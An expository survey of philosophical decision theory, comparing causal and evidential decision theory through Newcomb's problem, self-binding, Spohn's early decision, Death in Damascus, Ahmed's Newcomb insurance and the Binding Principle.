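Sometimes a CDT agent never has the chance to bind herself in time. Meacham imagines a predictor who makes the forecast before the agent is born. Even at her first choice, binding herself to take one box would not affect what is in it and would only commit her to giving up $1,000. Even if she could bind herself to any comprehensive strategy at every choice she ever faces, she would still take both boxes and probably end up with $1,000. An EDT agent takes one box in this case without needing to bind herself.

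Meacham also considers an agent who has always known what is in the boxes, because that knowledge is part of her initial credences. For an EDT agent in this position, committing to one box would never be good news about what the opaque box contains. If she has always known that it is empty, she takes both boxes and gets a thousand dollars, even if she can bind herself.

He does not think this makes the two theories equal. The CDT agent can predict that people who take one box will usually end up richer, and she takes both anyway. The EDT agent who has always known that her box is empty never expects to gain by taking it alone. This difference matters to the argument from wealth. The CDT agent's case is also easier to imagine. A predictor might base a rough forecast on what the agent's parents are like, but it is hard to see how anyone could be born knowing what is in a particular box.

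### Spohn's early decision

Perhaps a CDT agent can have made her decision early enough without having thought about the boxes. Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, argues on this basis that causal decision theorists should take one box, although he had long been a two-boxer. His argument depends on separating an act from the decision that causes it. He defines a decision as a state of mind, a set of beliefs and desires that ends in an intention. Causal decision theorists usually leave this state out of their diagrams and treat the act as uncaused. Spohn includes it and asks what it might cause besides the act.

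Spohn first explains the idea with the toxin puzzle. In his version, the prize is $10,000, and a brain scanner checks by midnight whether you intend to drink the toxin the next day. If you leave the decision until the next day, it can't affect the scan, and you will not drink. But the scientist has asked you to decide before midnight. A decision to drink made by then causes the scanner to detect your intention and also causes you to drink the next day. Deciding to drink brings you $10,000 and a few hours of sickness, while deciding not to drink brings you neither, so you decide to drink. Spohn counts you as decided only if you will not reconsider, which makes his early decision much like a binding act.

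In Newcomb's problem, the act and the forecast are strongly correlated but neither causes the other, so they presumably have a common cause. The philosopher Ellery Eells had suggested that some unknown factor influences both the forecast and your decision. On that account, once you know your own beliefs and desires, your act gives you no further information about the factor or the forecast, and you should take both boxes. Spohn proposes that the decision itself is the common cause. Deciding to take one box would then make you take it and would also have led the predictor to put the million in, so CDT would favour that decision because of its effects.

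The act still has no influence on the forecast. But a diagram that omits the decision and keeps the act and the forecast needs an arrow from the act back to the earlier forecast to represent their correlation. Spohn calls this arrow, which results from omitting their common cause, a "shadow arrow" and denies that it represents backward causation.

Spohn uses two stories about smoking to show why he does not regard this as EDT. Suppose smoking is harmless, but a gene causes both the desire to smoke and lung cancer. Spohn agrees with other causal decision theorists that someone who has the desire may as well smoke. Now suppose that the desire itself causes cancer, by some route that does not involve smoking. It would then be better not to have the desire, and Spohn holds that a rational person would not have it and so would not smoke. Smoking is evidence of cancer in both stories, but Spohn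 takes that evidence into account only in the second, where the agent's own state of mind causes both the smoking and the cancer.

The weak point is the timing. In the usual story, you first hear about the boxes after the predictor has made its forecast, so it seems that you can only decide then. Spohn replies that you may have been committed to taking one box all along, simply by being rational, and that deliberating only makes you aware of it. He compares this to your belief that there are no polar bears in Africa, which you held long before anyone asked. The predictor could have observed how consistently rational you were and concluded that you would take one box. Spohn concedes that this may be "the weak part" of his treatment of Newcomb's problem, though he does not think it affects his treatment of the toxin puzzle.

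Schwarz presents Spohn's proposal as advice to bind ourselves in advance to taking one box, in case we ever face the problem. Neal presents it as the claim that we have already made the decision before the forecast, even if we have never considered the question. Neal's description is closer to what Spohn wrote, because Spohn's claim is supposed to apply even to someone who has just been shown the boxes, and advice to bind oneself in advance is useless to her.

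However, if she has been committed all along, she has nothing left to decide, like Ulysses at the mast. If she has not, a decision now comes too late to influence the forecast, and CDT recommends taking both boxes. Spohn has described a decision that would be worth having made, but he has not given someone who has yet to make it a reason to take one box.

### Neal on reconsidering

Neal makes the ability to change one's mind a condition of Newcomb's problem. After the predictor has filled the boxes, the participant has plenty of time to think, and even pen and paper, and she is free to reconsider whatever view she held before. Neal means "free" in the ordinary sense, which does not require her choice to be undetermined, so a predictor might still forecast it well. He objects that Spohn's account conflicts with the common-sense idea that people can rethink an earlier view and reach a quite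 different conclusion.

Spohn's own change of mind supports Neal here. By his account, he was a convinced two-boxer from 1976 until a few years before he wrote the paper. A predictor who had examined him in 1990 would have found no commitment to one box, however rational he was. Views about Newcomb's problem are much less stable than views about polar bears in Africa.

Neal also thinks the puzzle requires time to deliberate after the forecast. If the participant did all her thinking before it, her thoughts might influence the prediction, and EDT and CDT might no longer disagree. He criticises the philosopher Peter Slezak's suggestion that a predictor might use brain recordings, which can reveal a decision 350 to 400 milliseconds before the person is aware of it. Such a predictor would fit Spohn's diagram very well, since the decision would cause both the recording and the act. But the participant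 would have less than half a second left, which Neal considers ridiculous as a version of Newcomb's problem. He therefore disagrees with Spohn mainly about whether someone who can no longer change her mind still faces the original problem, and less about CDT.

### Possibly being the simulation

Neal thinks a nearly perfect predictor must simulate the person whose choice it forecasts. On the functionalist view he relies on, a mind depends on how a system works and not on what it is made of, so the simulated person would be conscious and her experience would be just like the real participant's. A CDT agent who, for all she knows, is the simulation could also influence the forecast while she deliberates.

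She needs very little credence in being the simulation for CDT to recommend one box. Let *r* be that credence.

- If she is the simulation, taking one box instead of two makes the real participant $1,000,000 richer.
- If she is the real participant, taking one box instead of two costs her $1,000.

Taking one box is better whenever *r* × $1,000,000 is more than (1 − *r*) × $1,000, which is true when *r* is above about 0.1%. If she thinks the two possibilities are equally likely, taking one box is better by $499,500.

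The calculation assumes that a simulated person would care about the real participant's money as if it were her own. That seems natural if she thinks of herself as the same person, but less so if she thinks of the participant as a stranger who resembles her. Neal also grants that one might think simulation breaks the rules of Newcomb's problem. If the simulations are somewhat unreliable and the predictor runs several, he finds that a participant may do best by choosing at random.

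Spohn and Neal both place a decision earlier in time than the forecast, but Neal's participant does not have to commit to anything. She can change her mind right up to the end because, for all she knows, the predictor has not yet made the forecast.

### Paying to avoid one's own choice

In the cases so far, a CDT agent pays to influence a forecast. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a CDT agent who pays after the forecast has been made, because he expects to choose badly later. In their example, a seller offers a buyer two boxes at $1 each, and he may buy one or neither. The day before, she put $3 in each box she predicted he would not buy. Her predictions are right 75% of the time.

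Whichever box he buys, there is only a 25% chance that it contains the $3, so he gets back 75 cents on average for his dollar and loses 25 cents. EDT recommends buying neither. Under CDT, he uses his credences about what is already in the boxes, without revising them in light of his choice. He knows that at least one box contains money, because the seller cannot have predicted that he would buy both. His credence that the first box contains money and his credence that the second does must therefore add up to at least 1, so one of them is at least 0.5. For that box, the expected gain is at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50, and he buys it. Once he has paid, he agrees with the seller that the box is probably empty.

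The seller needs to predict the buyer only slightly better than chance. If she were right 55% of the time, she could put $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3. A CDT buyer would still expect to gain at least 5 cents from one of them, while she would make 5.5 cents on average. People are often more predictable than that. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online program that plays rock-paper-scissors and had reportedly won 61% more rounds than it lost, over about 2.2 million rounds.

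A buyer could avoid the loss by tossing a coin that the seller cannot predict. However, under CDT he never strictly prefers tossing the coin to choosing the better-looking box, and the seller could discourage him by emptying both boxes if she saw him toss it.

In the extended version, the seller makes her prediction on Sunday and offers the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel the sale if the buyer pays her 20 cents. She has not tried to predict whether he will accept, and he cannot commit on Monday to what he will do on Tuesday.

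| What the buyer does | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Pays on Monday | −$0.20, for certain |
| Declines on Monday, buys a box on Tuesday | −$0.25 |
| Declines on Monday, buys nothing on Tuesday | $0 |

On Monday, a CDT buyer foresees that he will buy a box on Tuesday and that it will probably be empty. He expects to lose 25 cents on the purchase, so he pays 20 cents to avoid it. He could have kept all his money by declining both Monday's offer and Tuesday's. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this a Dutch book, a set of transactions that an agent is willing to make although together they guarantee a loss. The trouble comes from what he will do on Tuesday. As they point out, someone who followed EDT on Monday would also pay if he knew that he would follow CDT on Tuesday.

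A causalist may reply that it is unfair to expect decisions made at different times to be consistent. CDT also favours committing to one box before Newcomb's predictor makes a forecast but taking both boxes afterwards, because a commitment can influence the forecast only if it is made beforehand. Most decision theorists do not think this refutes CDT. Evidential decision theorists cannot fairly object, since their own advice changes in the same way when the boxes are transparent.

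Oesterheld and Conitzer accept this defence for Newcomb's problem but not for the sale. In Newcomb's problem, an event between the two decisions explains the change. The agent loses her influence over the forecast or, in the transparent case, sees what is in the boxes. In the sale, nothing similar happens between Monday and Tuesday. The seller made her prediction on Sunday, and the buyer learns nothing new about the boxes. Unlike Ulysses, he also wants the same things on both days. He values the purchase differently on Tuesday only because it has become his present choice.

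If he could bind himself on Monday, he would be choosing after the prediction had been made. By the same reasoning as on Tuesday, he would expect to gain at least 50 cents by committing himself to buying the box that looked better. He would no longer pay the 20 cents, but the purchase would lose him 25 cents on average. CDT would lead him to commit to buying nothing only if he could bind himself before the seller made her prediction on Sunday.

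Oesterheld and Conitzer consider changing CDT so that on Tuesday the buyer follows the policy he would have committed himself to on Monday. He would then decline to pay the 20 cents, but the change would not help him if the sale were his only decision. It also makes the theory's recommendations depend on trivial matters. Suppose a predictor examines an agent on Friday and she faces Newcomb's boxes on Saturday. If she also had to decide on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, the revised rule could recommend taking one box, because a commitment made on Thursday could still have influenced the forecast. Without the peppermint, her first decision would be on Saturday, and the rule would recommend taking both.

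They also suggest that the buyer might have a range of credences instead of a single one, including some on which the first box is probably empty and some on which the second is. If he judged each purchase by the credences that make it look worst, he would buy nothing, and he would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. But he would turn down the two boxes on sale at a dollar each while certain that at least one contained three dollars.

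## Taking one's own act as given while deliberating

The buyer who pays 20 cents on Monday to escape Tuesday's sale treats his own later purchase as a fact to plan around. He could instead have reminded himself that he would be free to buy nothing on Tuesday, and kept his 20 cents. Agents who cannot bind themselves often have to choose between predicting what they will do later and counting on themselves to do the right thing. It is less clear that an agent can predict the act she is deciding on now, and both EDT and CDT have difficulties when she tries.

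### Planning around a later act

Meacham describes an alcoholic who enjoys the atmosphere at her local bar but expects to give in and drink if she goes. Suppose an evening at home is worth 2 to her, an evening at the bar without drinking is worth 10, and an evening of drinking there is worth −20. She is 80% sure she would drink if she went.

If she predicts her own behaviour as she would a friend's, going has an expected utility of 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × (−20) = −14, and she stays at home. EDT and CDT agree, because going to the bar is evidence that she will drink and would also help cause it.

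If she thinks of staying sober as something she can simply do, she compares 10 with 2 and goes out. Her optimism has not made her less likely to drink, so she should still expect −14 from going out, by her own credences.

If she can bind herself, perhaps by getting the barman to agree not to serve her no matter what she says, she goes out, stays sober and gets 10. She would give up as much as 8 for that arrangement.

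EDT ranks the strategy of going to the bar and not drinking above any strategy of staying at home, yet it recommends staying at home. Meacham explains that the ranking and the recommendation answer different questions. The ranking compares how good it would be to follow each strategy without fail. When the agent decides whether to go out, she must also allow for the chance that she will not stick to her strategy, because without a binding act she can choose whether to leave the house but cannot choose a strategy.

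Optimism would be reasonable if it made her less likely to drink. With these utilities, going out is better than staying at home if her credence that she would drink is below 8/30, or about 27%. Suppose that making a firm resolution beforehand would cut the risk from 80% to 20%. Going out would then be worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4, and she should make the resolution and go. But the resolution would then be one of her present acts, and she would be counting its likely effect in the ordinary way. How much it would help depends on what she is like, and the best evidence about that is what happened after her earlier resolutions.

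One might still feel that she is using her own weakness as an excuse. The standard example of this worry comes from Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter's *Oughts, Options, and Actualism* (1986). Professor Procrastinate is the best person to review a book and has been asked to do so. It would be best if he accepted and wrote the review, and worst if he accepted and did not write it, since the editor would then have no review. Declining would be better than that but not as good as writing it, because someone else would do an adequate job. Procrastinate could write the review, but if he accepted, he would keep putting it off and never write it.

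Jackson and Pargetter defend actualism, and think that Procrastinate ought to decline because accepting would in fact lead to the worst result. Possibilists reply that he ought to accept, since accepting is part of the best course open to him and only his own laziness prevents him from following it. They object that actualism lets people escape their duties by being unreliable. Actualists can answer that an editor who followed the possibilist's advice would be left without a review, and that telling Procrastinate to accept does nothing to make him write.

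Jackson and Pargetter accept an odd consequence of actualism, which judges each course of action by what would happen if the agent took it. Professor Procrastinate ought to accept the invitation and write the review, because doing both would have the best result. He also ought to decline, because if he accepted he would not write it. So he ought to do each of two things, though he cannot do both.

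Brian Hedden (2015) avoids this in *Options and Diachronic Tragedy* by holding that an agent's options at a given time are only the decisions she is able to make at that time. Procrastinate can decide today to accept, or even to accept and write. But he cannot do next month's writing today, so accepting-and-writing is not among his present options. If deciding to accept and write would only lead to his accepting and then doing nothing, he should decide to decline. The writing becomes an option when he sits down at his desk, and we can criticise him if he puts it off then.

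*Options for Decision Theory* (Mullen, 2018) gives another argument for treating options as decisions. Mullen retells a case in which Mary straps down Benny's right arm without his noticing and then asks him to raise it. Benny decides to raise it, his nerves fire and his muscles tense, but the arm doesn't move. If raising his arm counted as one of his options, decision theory could require him to do something he can't. But he was able to decide to raise it. Mullen concludes that an agent's options are typically the decisions she is certain she can make.

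On either version, the drinker at home has to predict what she will do at the bar, because she cannot decide it yet, or at least cannot rely on a decision she makes now. On Hedden's view, a binding act would help her by making her later abstention, which she can otherwise only predict, the result of something she can decide at home.

### Being certain of the present act

In a 1929 paper, the philosopher Frank Ramsey distinguished between predicting a later act and predicting a present one. Liu and Price (2019) report in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* that he thought someone could ask about her future conduct, "Shall I be able to keep it up?", and treat this as a factual question, but "only by dissociating one's future self". He did not think the act she is now choosing raises a factual question for her, since it is up to her whether she does it.

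The drinker can take this detached view of the rest of her evening while she is still at home. But if she goes out and, while looking at the menu, takes it as given that she will order a whisky, it is hard to see what she is still deciding.

EDT also faces a mathematical difficulty, because the conditional credences it uses are ratios whose divisor is the agent's credence in the act. Suppose an agent in Newcomb's problem is almost sure that she will take both boxes and has a credence of only 0.001 that she will take one. If her credence that she will take one box and find the million is 0.00099, the ratio is 0.99, and taking one box has an expected utility of $990,000. The ratio is defined for any credence above zero that she will take one box, however small. But if that credence is zero, the ratio is 0/0, which is undefined, and she cannot compare the two acts.

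A model that uses this formula to rank an agent's acts must therefore give each act a positive probability. This is awkward for an evidentialist who knows what she will do. Once she works out that taking one box is better, she might well become certain that she will do so, and EDT could then no longer rank it above taking both.

She can avoid this by treating conditional credence as basic instead of defining it as a ratio. Ramsey thought one could have a degree of belief in *q* given *p* without any definite degree of belief in *p*, and several later philosophers have agreed. An agent who is certain that she will take both boxes could then still be 99% confident of getting the million on the supposition that she takes only one.

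CDT does not have this problem, because its formula contains no credence conditional on the act. A causalist who is certain that he will take both boxes can still calculate what taking only one would bring him. But his credence that the million is there depends on what he expects to do. If he thinks the predictor is 99% accurate and his credence that he will take one box is *x*, his credence that the million is there should be 0.99*x* + 0.01(1 − *x*). In Newcomb's problem this does not affect his choice, since taking both is $1,000 better whatever *x* is.

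### Whether deliberation excludes self-prediction

Some philosophers deny that an agent can have such a credence about her own act while she is still deliberating. In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi (2007) defends a weak form of this claim. He holds that the agent can be certain that she will choose one of her options, but she cannot be certain which one, or rule any of them out. In his theory, an agent's certainties determine what she regards as seriously possible. If she were certain that she would order tea, ordering coffee would no longer be a serious possibility, and she would have nothing to deliberate about.

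This weak thesis is convenient for EDT because it implies that no option has a credence of zero while the agent is deliberating. But Levi and Spohn also defended a stronger thesis, on which she cannot have any credence about which option she will choose. The ratio formula would then fail to define credences conditional on an act, even one she is seriously considering, because it divides by her credence that she will perform the act.

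In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, Rabinowicz examines two arguments for the stronger thesis, one of which relies on betting. Suppose a woman is deciding whether to go to a concert and slightly prefers to stay at home. A friend offers her a bet that pays her $50 if she goes and costs her $10 if she stays. She accepts and puts on her coat. Her acceptance shows that she cares more about the money than about staying in, but not how confident she was of going. She might have accepted even if she had been sure a minute earlier that she would stay at home.

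Ramsey took a credence to be a disposition to accept certain bets. Liu and Price show that, on this view, one cannot have credences about the act one is choosing, because a bet on the act just adds a prize for performing it. Rabinowicz and James Joyce, a causal decision theorist, reply that it follows only that such credences are hard to measure. Rabinowicz infers that credences and betting are less closely connected than they first appear.

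The other argument is that these credences are useless. An agent who reasons "I will probably do this, so I should" is making a mistake, so it seems she could do without the probability. Joyce (2002) agrees that the probability should play no part in justifying her act, but he thinks we need it to explain how she comes to act as she does.

In Joyce's account, which Liu and Price quote at length, a decision is distinct from the act it leads to. Someone who regards an act as under her control is certain that she will do it if she decides to. As she deliberates, she becomes more confident that she will decide on whichever option looks better, and when she is certain, she has decided. Joyce answers the worry that this lets her believe whatever she likes about herself by arguing, following David Velleman, that these beliefs are self-fulfilling. If being sure that she will decide to go to the concert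 is enough to make her decide to go, the belief supplies its own evidence.

Joyce argued in 2007 that a deliberating agent may ignore any evidence about how she is likely to act in the decision she is making now, but not evidence about acts that will result from later deliberation. So the drinker at home has to consider her record when she predicts what will happen at the bar, but she may ignore it once she is there deciding what to order. Vavova, in a reply to Alan Hájek, similarly describes the thesis that deliberation excludes prediction as the claim that it is irrational to take such evidence into account while deliberating.

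Liu and Price conclude that Joyce's disagreement with Levi is largely verbal. Both sides think that an agent making up her mind is not trying to find out a fact about herself in the usual way. Joyce calls the agent's growing intention a kind of belief, while Ramsey would reserve "belief" for states that respond to evidence. Liu and Price point out that one could easily add credences about present acts to Ramsey's model, which lacks them. For example, a man's phone might estimate, from his restaurant bookings and past purchases, how likely he is to do each thing he is considering. If we count the phone's figures as his credences, he has credences about his present acts. Whether we should count them depends on what we mean by "his credences".

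Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, thinks the thesis is false. He rejects the arguments from betting and uselessness, along with others that appeal to the nature of agency. He also thinks the thesis would have wider consequences. If people lost credences every time they deliberated, gaps in their credences would be ordinary, and this would threaten the ratio formula and the standard account of how to revise beliefs in light of evidence.

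Liu and Price's diagnosis that the dispute is merely verbal fits causalists better than evidentialists. Joyce does not use the probability of an act to evaluate it, so little in his theory of choice depends on whether we call that probability a credence. An evidentialist who uses the ratio formula has to divide by the act's probability. For her, the dispute is merely verbal if she is willing to treat conditional credence as basic instead.

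### Death in Damascus

In some decisions, what a causalist expects to do does affect which act looks best to him. In a story by Gibbard and Harper, Death keeps an appointment book listing where he will look for each person. He wrote the entries weeks in advance, using very reliable predictions of where people would be. A man in Damascus learns that he has an appointment with Death tomorrow. He can stay in Damascus or go to Aleppo, and he will die if and only if he is in the city named in the book.

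Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, discusses a version in which Tereza values surviving at 10 and the journey costs her 1:

| | Death is in Damascus | Death is in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| She stays in Damascus | 0 | 10 |
| She flees to Aleppo | 9 | −1 |

Suppose that Death is right 99% of the time. EDT recommends staying, because she will almost certainly die either way and staying avoids the journey. Staying has an expected utility of 0.01 × 10 = 0.1, compared with 0.01 × 9 + 0.99 × (−1) = −0.9 for fleeing.

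Under CDT, Tereza evaluates both acts using the same credence about where Death is. If she supposes that she will stay, she should be 99% sure that he is in Damascus, so fleeing has a causal expected utility of 8.9 and staying 0.1. If she supposes that she will flee, she should be 99% sure that he is in Aleppo, so fleeing has a causal expected utility of −0.9 and staying 9.9. Whichever act she takes as given, the other looks much better. Meacham calls this decision instability.

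EDT as usually formulated cannot be unstable in this way. Once Tereza has supposed that she will flee, the evidential expected utility of staying is undefined, so she cannot compare the two acts. Meacham doubts that EDT would be unstable even if we treated conditional credence as basic.

Gibbard and Harper did not think the instability counts against CDT. If the man finds evidence that he will end up in Aleppo, the same evidence suggests that Damascus would be safer for him, and the reverse is also true. They considered this a strange feature of his situation that a good theory ought to reflect. Meacham adds that the instability does not make him behave oddly, since he will still go to one city or the other.

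A causalist may also insist that only the agent's beliefs before she chooses matter. Mullen understands decision theory this way. If Tereza starts out 70% sure that Death is in Damascus, fleeing is worth 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × (−1) = 6 and staying is worth 3, so CDT recommends that she flee. She will regret this as soon as she has decided, but the regret comes too late to affect the recommendation. The weakness of this reply is that she can foresee the regret. The reasoning she has just completed is evidence about what she will do, and so about where Death is, and she has to ignore that evidence to act on the values 6 and 3.

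Richard Jeffrey, who developed the standard form of EDT, proposed that agents should take such evidence into account by choosing ratifiable acts. An act is ratifiable if it still looks best when the agent supposes that she has finally decided on it. The test has to separate deciding from acting, since otherwise Tereza would have to suppose that she both flees and stays. She instead supposes that she has decided to flee and asks how she would fare if, through some slip, she stayed.

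In Newcomb's problem, this test leads an evidentialist to take both boxes. Suppose the prediction tracks what she decides, and a slip afterwards gives no further evidence about the prediction. If she has decided to take one box, she should be 99% confident that the million is there. Taking one box is then worth $990,000, but taking both by a slip would be worth $991,000, so one-boxing is not ratifiable. If she has decided to take both, taking both is worth $11,000 and taking only one by a slip would be worth $10,000, so two-boxing is ratifiable.

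In Death in Damascus, neither act passes Jeffrey's ratifiability test. His version of EDT is therefore unstable too, as Meacham notes, and it gives Tereza no recommendation unless someone supplements it.

In Brian Skyrms's model of continued deliberation, as Khan explains, an agent's credence that she will choose an act rises when the act looks better than the alternative and falls when it looks worse. The credence changes faster when the difference in expected utility is larger. As Tereza becomes more confident that she will flee, she also becomes more confident that Death is in Aleppo, which makes fleeing less attractive.

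Her credences stop changing when the two acts look equally good. If *q* is her credence that Death is in Aleppo, staying is worth 10*q* and fleeing 9 − 10*q*, and these are equal when *q* = 0.45. With a 99% accurate Death, her credence that she will flee is then also about 0.45. (Khan gives 0.474, roughly the result if the journey counts against fleeing only when she survives.) She has now stopped deliberating without deciding. In Joyce's theory she could hand the choice over to a suitable chance device, but in Skyrms's model she can only choose to stay or to flee.

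Other philosophers have hoped that this kind of self-knowledge would bring EDT and CDT into agreement. On Eells's account of Newcomb's problem, even an evidentialist should take both boxes once she knows her own beliefs and desires. Simon Huttegger combined this idea with Skyrms's model, so that the agent gradually gains this self-knowledge as she deliberates. Khan shows that in Newcomb's problem the agent always ends up taking both boxes, however she comes to treat her act and the prediction as independent. In Tereza's problem, the result depends on how she comes to treat them as independent. In many cases Huttegger's evidentialist reaches a firm decision while the causalist remains undecided, so the two theories still disagree.

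Paul Weirich and Reed Richter object to CDT on different grounds. They argue that, even in cases like this, an agent should generally be permitted to know what she will do before she does it. But if Tereza knew that she was going to flee, fleeing would not maximise causal expected utility, so she cannot both follow CDT and know what she will do. Levi would reject this objection for an agent who is still deliberating, because he thinks nobody can know at that stage what they will do. The objection seems stronger after she has decided. People who have booked a train for tomorrow usually know that they will be on it, and it would be strange if rationality required Tereza to lose her knowledge of what she will do each time she acquired it.

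### A walker who keeps turning back

Meacham also discusses a version of the story, suggested by Richter, in which instability does lead to odd behaviour. The man is in the desert halfway between Damascus and Aleppo, an hour's walk from each, and he decides separately about each step. Nightfall is five hours away. If he is not in a city by then, Death's jackals will eat him, which is a worse way to die than meeting Death in town. He is tired, hungry and thirsty, and wants to arrive as soon as he can.

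If he follows CDT, he might set out towards Aleppo. As he walks, he becomes more confident that he will end up there, and therefore that Death is waiting there, so he turns round. After a while he has the same thought about Damascus and turns round again. He keeps turning back until he has only just enough time to reach a city before dark, then hurries to the nearer one. This adds about four hours to his time in the desert, and he probably still dies.

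He could have predicted all this before he took a step. Since he knows that he tends to turn round, it is unclear why walking towards Aleppo should make him more confident of arriving there. But if his confidence did not rise, he would have no reason to turn round and would arrive, so it should have risen. Meacham avoids this puzzle by stipulating that after each step the man has some chance of involuntarily taking another in a random direction, and perhaps another after that. A step towards Aleppo then makes him slightly more likely to end up there, whatever he intends.

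If he can bind himself, he picks a city, commits himself to walking there, and arrives within the hour. Choosing which commitment to make is still unstable, because as soon as he leans towards binding himself to Aleppo, binding himself to Damascus looks better. Binding doesn't change his chance of dying, but it means he faces this instability only once instead of at every step.

The drinker expects to be tempted, and she thinks now that giving in would be a mistake. The walker, by contrast, wants the same things throughout the afternoon, and he follows CDT correctly each time he turns round.

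### Newcomb insurance

An act that an agent has already performed can also serve as evidence, and EDT and CDT agree about how to use it. Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT, used this point in 2014 to construct a case he called Newcomb insurance, which Neal discusses in detail. The transparent box is empty, and the opaque box contains $100 if the predictor expected the participant to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. After she has taken one box or both, but before she opens anything, she must bet on whether the prediction was right. Betting that it was right wins her $25 or loses her $75, and betting that it was wrong wins her $75 or loses her $25.

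These bets are fair if the predictor is right 75% of the time. Suppose she is right 80% of the time. Once the participant has acted, betting that the prediction was right is worth 0.8 × $25 − 0.2 × $75 = $5 on average, and betting that it was wrong is worth −$5. A causalist can use her earlier act as evidence just as an evidentialist does, because she is no longer choosing it. Under either theory she bets that the prediction was right. Adding up the box and the bet gives these totals:

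| What she does | She was expected to take one | She was expected to take both |
|---|---|---|
| Takes one, bets "right" | $125 | −$75 |
| Takes one, bets "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| Takes both, bets "right" | $25 | $25 |
| Takes both, bets "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |

Each plan that includes betting "right" pays $50 less, whatever the prediction was, than the plan that differs from it at both stages. Taking one box and betting "right" does worse than taking both and betting "wrong", and taking both and betting "right" does worse than taking one and betting "wrong". So a causalist who bets "right" could have had $50 more either way. Two-boxers make the same complaint about people who take one box in the standard Newcomb's problem. Ahmed grants that the complaint also applies to EDT here, since EDT recommends taking one box and betting "right". He wants to show that the complaint is no reason to prefer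 CDT.

A causalist who foresees that she will bet "right" can settle on her first choice. Let *p* be her credence that the predictor expected her to take one box. Taking one box is worth $200*p* − $75 and taking both is worth $25, so she takes one if *p* is above 0.5. Both choices are ratifiable. If she supposes she will take one box, *p* is 0.8 and taking one is worth $85, which is more than $25. If she supposes she will take both, *p* is 0.2 and taking one is worth −$35, which is less. Her choice therefore depends on her initial hunch, although Neal observes that she might well distrust a hunch she had barely thought about.

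If she instead chooses a plan for both stages and trusts herself to carry it out, CDT rules out the plans that are $50 worse, which leaves the two that end in betting "wrong". Taking one box then brings $75 for certain, and taking both is worth $200*p* − $25. She is now in Tereza's position. Taking both is worth $135 if she supposes that she will take one box, but only $15 if she supposes that she will take both. Even if she settled on one of these plans, she would want to abandon it when it was time to bet. A binding act would hold her to the plan, but Ahmed would say that an agent who had one was no longer facing his problem.

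Neal replies that the case cannot arise in the form Ahmed needs. If the predictor simulates the participant's thoughts, she may be the simulation, and her choice may help determine what is in the box. Taking one box and betting "right" is then worth close to $125, since the prediction will almost certainly match her choice. This plan is the only ratifiable one, and no other can be worth more, so CDT and EDT both recommend it and the stages do not conflict.

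Neal argues that a predictor who uses only ordinary evidence cannot be accurate enough. He imagines a participant who chooses between plans by CDT, with a display that shows her current choice and a button that changes it. A bell tells her that ten minutes remain, but she does not know exactly when her choice will become final. Whenever the other choice starts to look better, she presses the button to switch to it, and this soon makes the one she left look better. Her final choice then depends on the timing of her last few presses, which might depend on an uncomfortable chair or a stray thought about dinner.

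A predictor who cannot foresee such details will predict the participant's choice no better than chance. She keeps pressing the button only while *p* stays near 0.5, where the two plans look equally good. If *p* is 0.5 and her final choice is independent of the prediction, the prediction is right half the time. At that accuracy, betting "right" would lose her $25 on average, and the second stage would no longer work as Ahmed describes. Neal adds that a rule against choosing at random would not help Ahmed, because it would amount to a rule against using CDT.

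Neal suggests that his argument might also apply to Oesterheld and Conitzer's sale of two boxes at a dollar each. The argument assumes that people who keep changing their minds are unpredictable, and the rock-paper-scissors program that Oesterheld and Conitzer cite is evidence against this. The program's opponents had a strong incentive to be unpredictable, yet it beat them much more often than they beat it. Predicting someone correctly more than 75% of the time in these conditions may well be impossible without simulating her. But Neal notes that a less accurate predictor would be enough if the prizes were changed. Likewise, Oesterheld and Conitzer's seller could make money by being right only 55% of the time if she put $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3.

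## Whether the inability to bind oneself excuses a decision theory

Some agents follow a standard decision theory correctly but would do much better if they could bind themselves. Eve loses her place in the Garden, the walker between Damascus and Aleppo wastes four hours in the desert, and an evidentialist who can see into both of Newcomb's boxes usually finds only a thousand dollars. Arntzenius and colleagues attribute the harm to the agents' inability to bind themselves, though one might instead take it as a reason to look for a better theory. Meacham works out what would follow if we always accepted that inability as an excuse for the theory.

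### The Binding Principle

According to the Binding Principle, a counterintuitive result does not count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves. Arntzenius and his co-authors did not state the principle in this form, but Meacham reports that they confirmed it as their position. The question is whether such results should count against a theory at all. Even if they do, they need not be fatal, since every rival theory may have marks against it too.

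Adam Elga, one of the co-authors, pointed out that the principle needs a restriction. Without one, it would excuse a rule that tells agents to maximise expected utility if they can bind themselves and minimise it if they cannot. This rule tells an agent who cannot bind herself to prefer losing a dollar to gaining one, but the principle would excuse it because only such agents get this absurd advice. Meacham therefore suggests limiting the principle to rules whose advice depends only on the agent's current credences, utilities and options. He thinks that two agents could be alike in all of these even if only one of them could bind herself, so the restricted principle does not cover Elga's rule.

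This restriction works only if agents can be wrong about what would bind them. If an agent always knew whether she could bind herself, that knowledge would be among her credences, and a rule as perverse as Elga's could use it. But EDT and CDT do not mention binding, so this loophole does not affect them.

### "Why ain'cha rich?"

Philosophers usually call the argument from the one-boxers' wealth "why ain'cha rich?", after a taunt Gibbard and Harper imagined someone putting to a causalist. Gibbard and Harper replied, as two-boxers usually do, that the predictor rewards irrationality.

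Meacham thinks this shows only that CDT is consistent. The acts a theory recommends are rational by that theory's standard, so a causalist who calls one-boxing irrational is restating his theory. An evidentialist will also deny that a predictor could reliably reward an irrational act, since on her view a reliable reward makes an act rational.

In *Why ain'cha rich?*, Schwarz gives the causalist another reply, that comparing people's winnings is relevant only if they faced the same choice. Most one-boxers had a million dollars in front of them, and most two-boxers did not. He imagines a dinner for decision theorists where guests who have defended CDT may order from a five-star menu, while guests who have defended EDT must choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. The causalists eat better, but nobody would take this as evidence for CDT.

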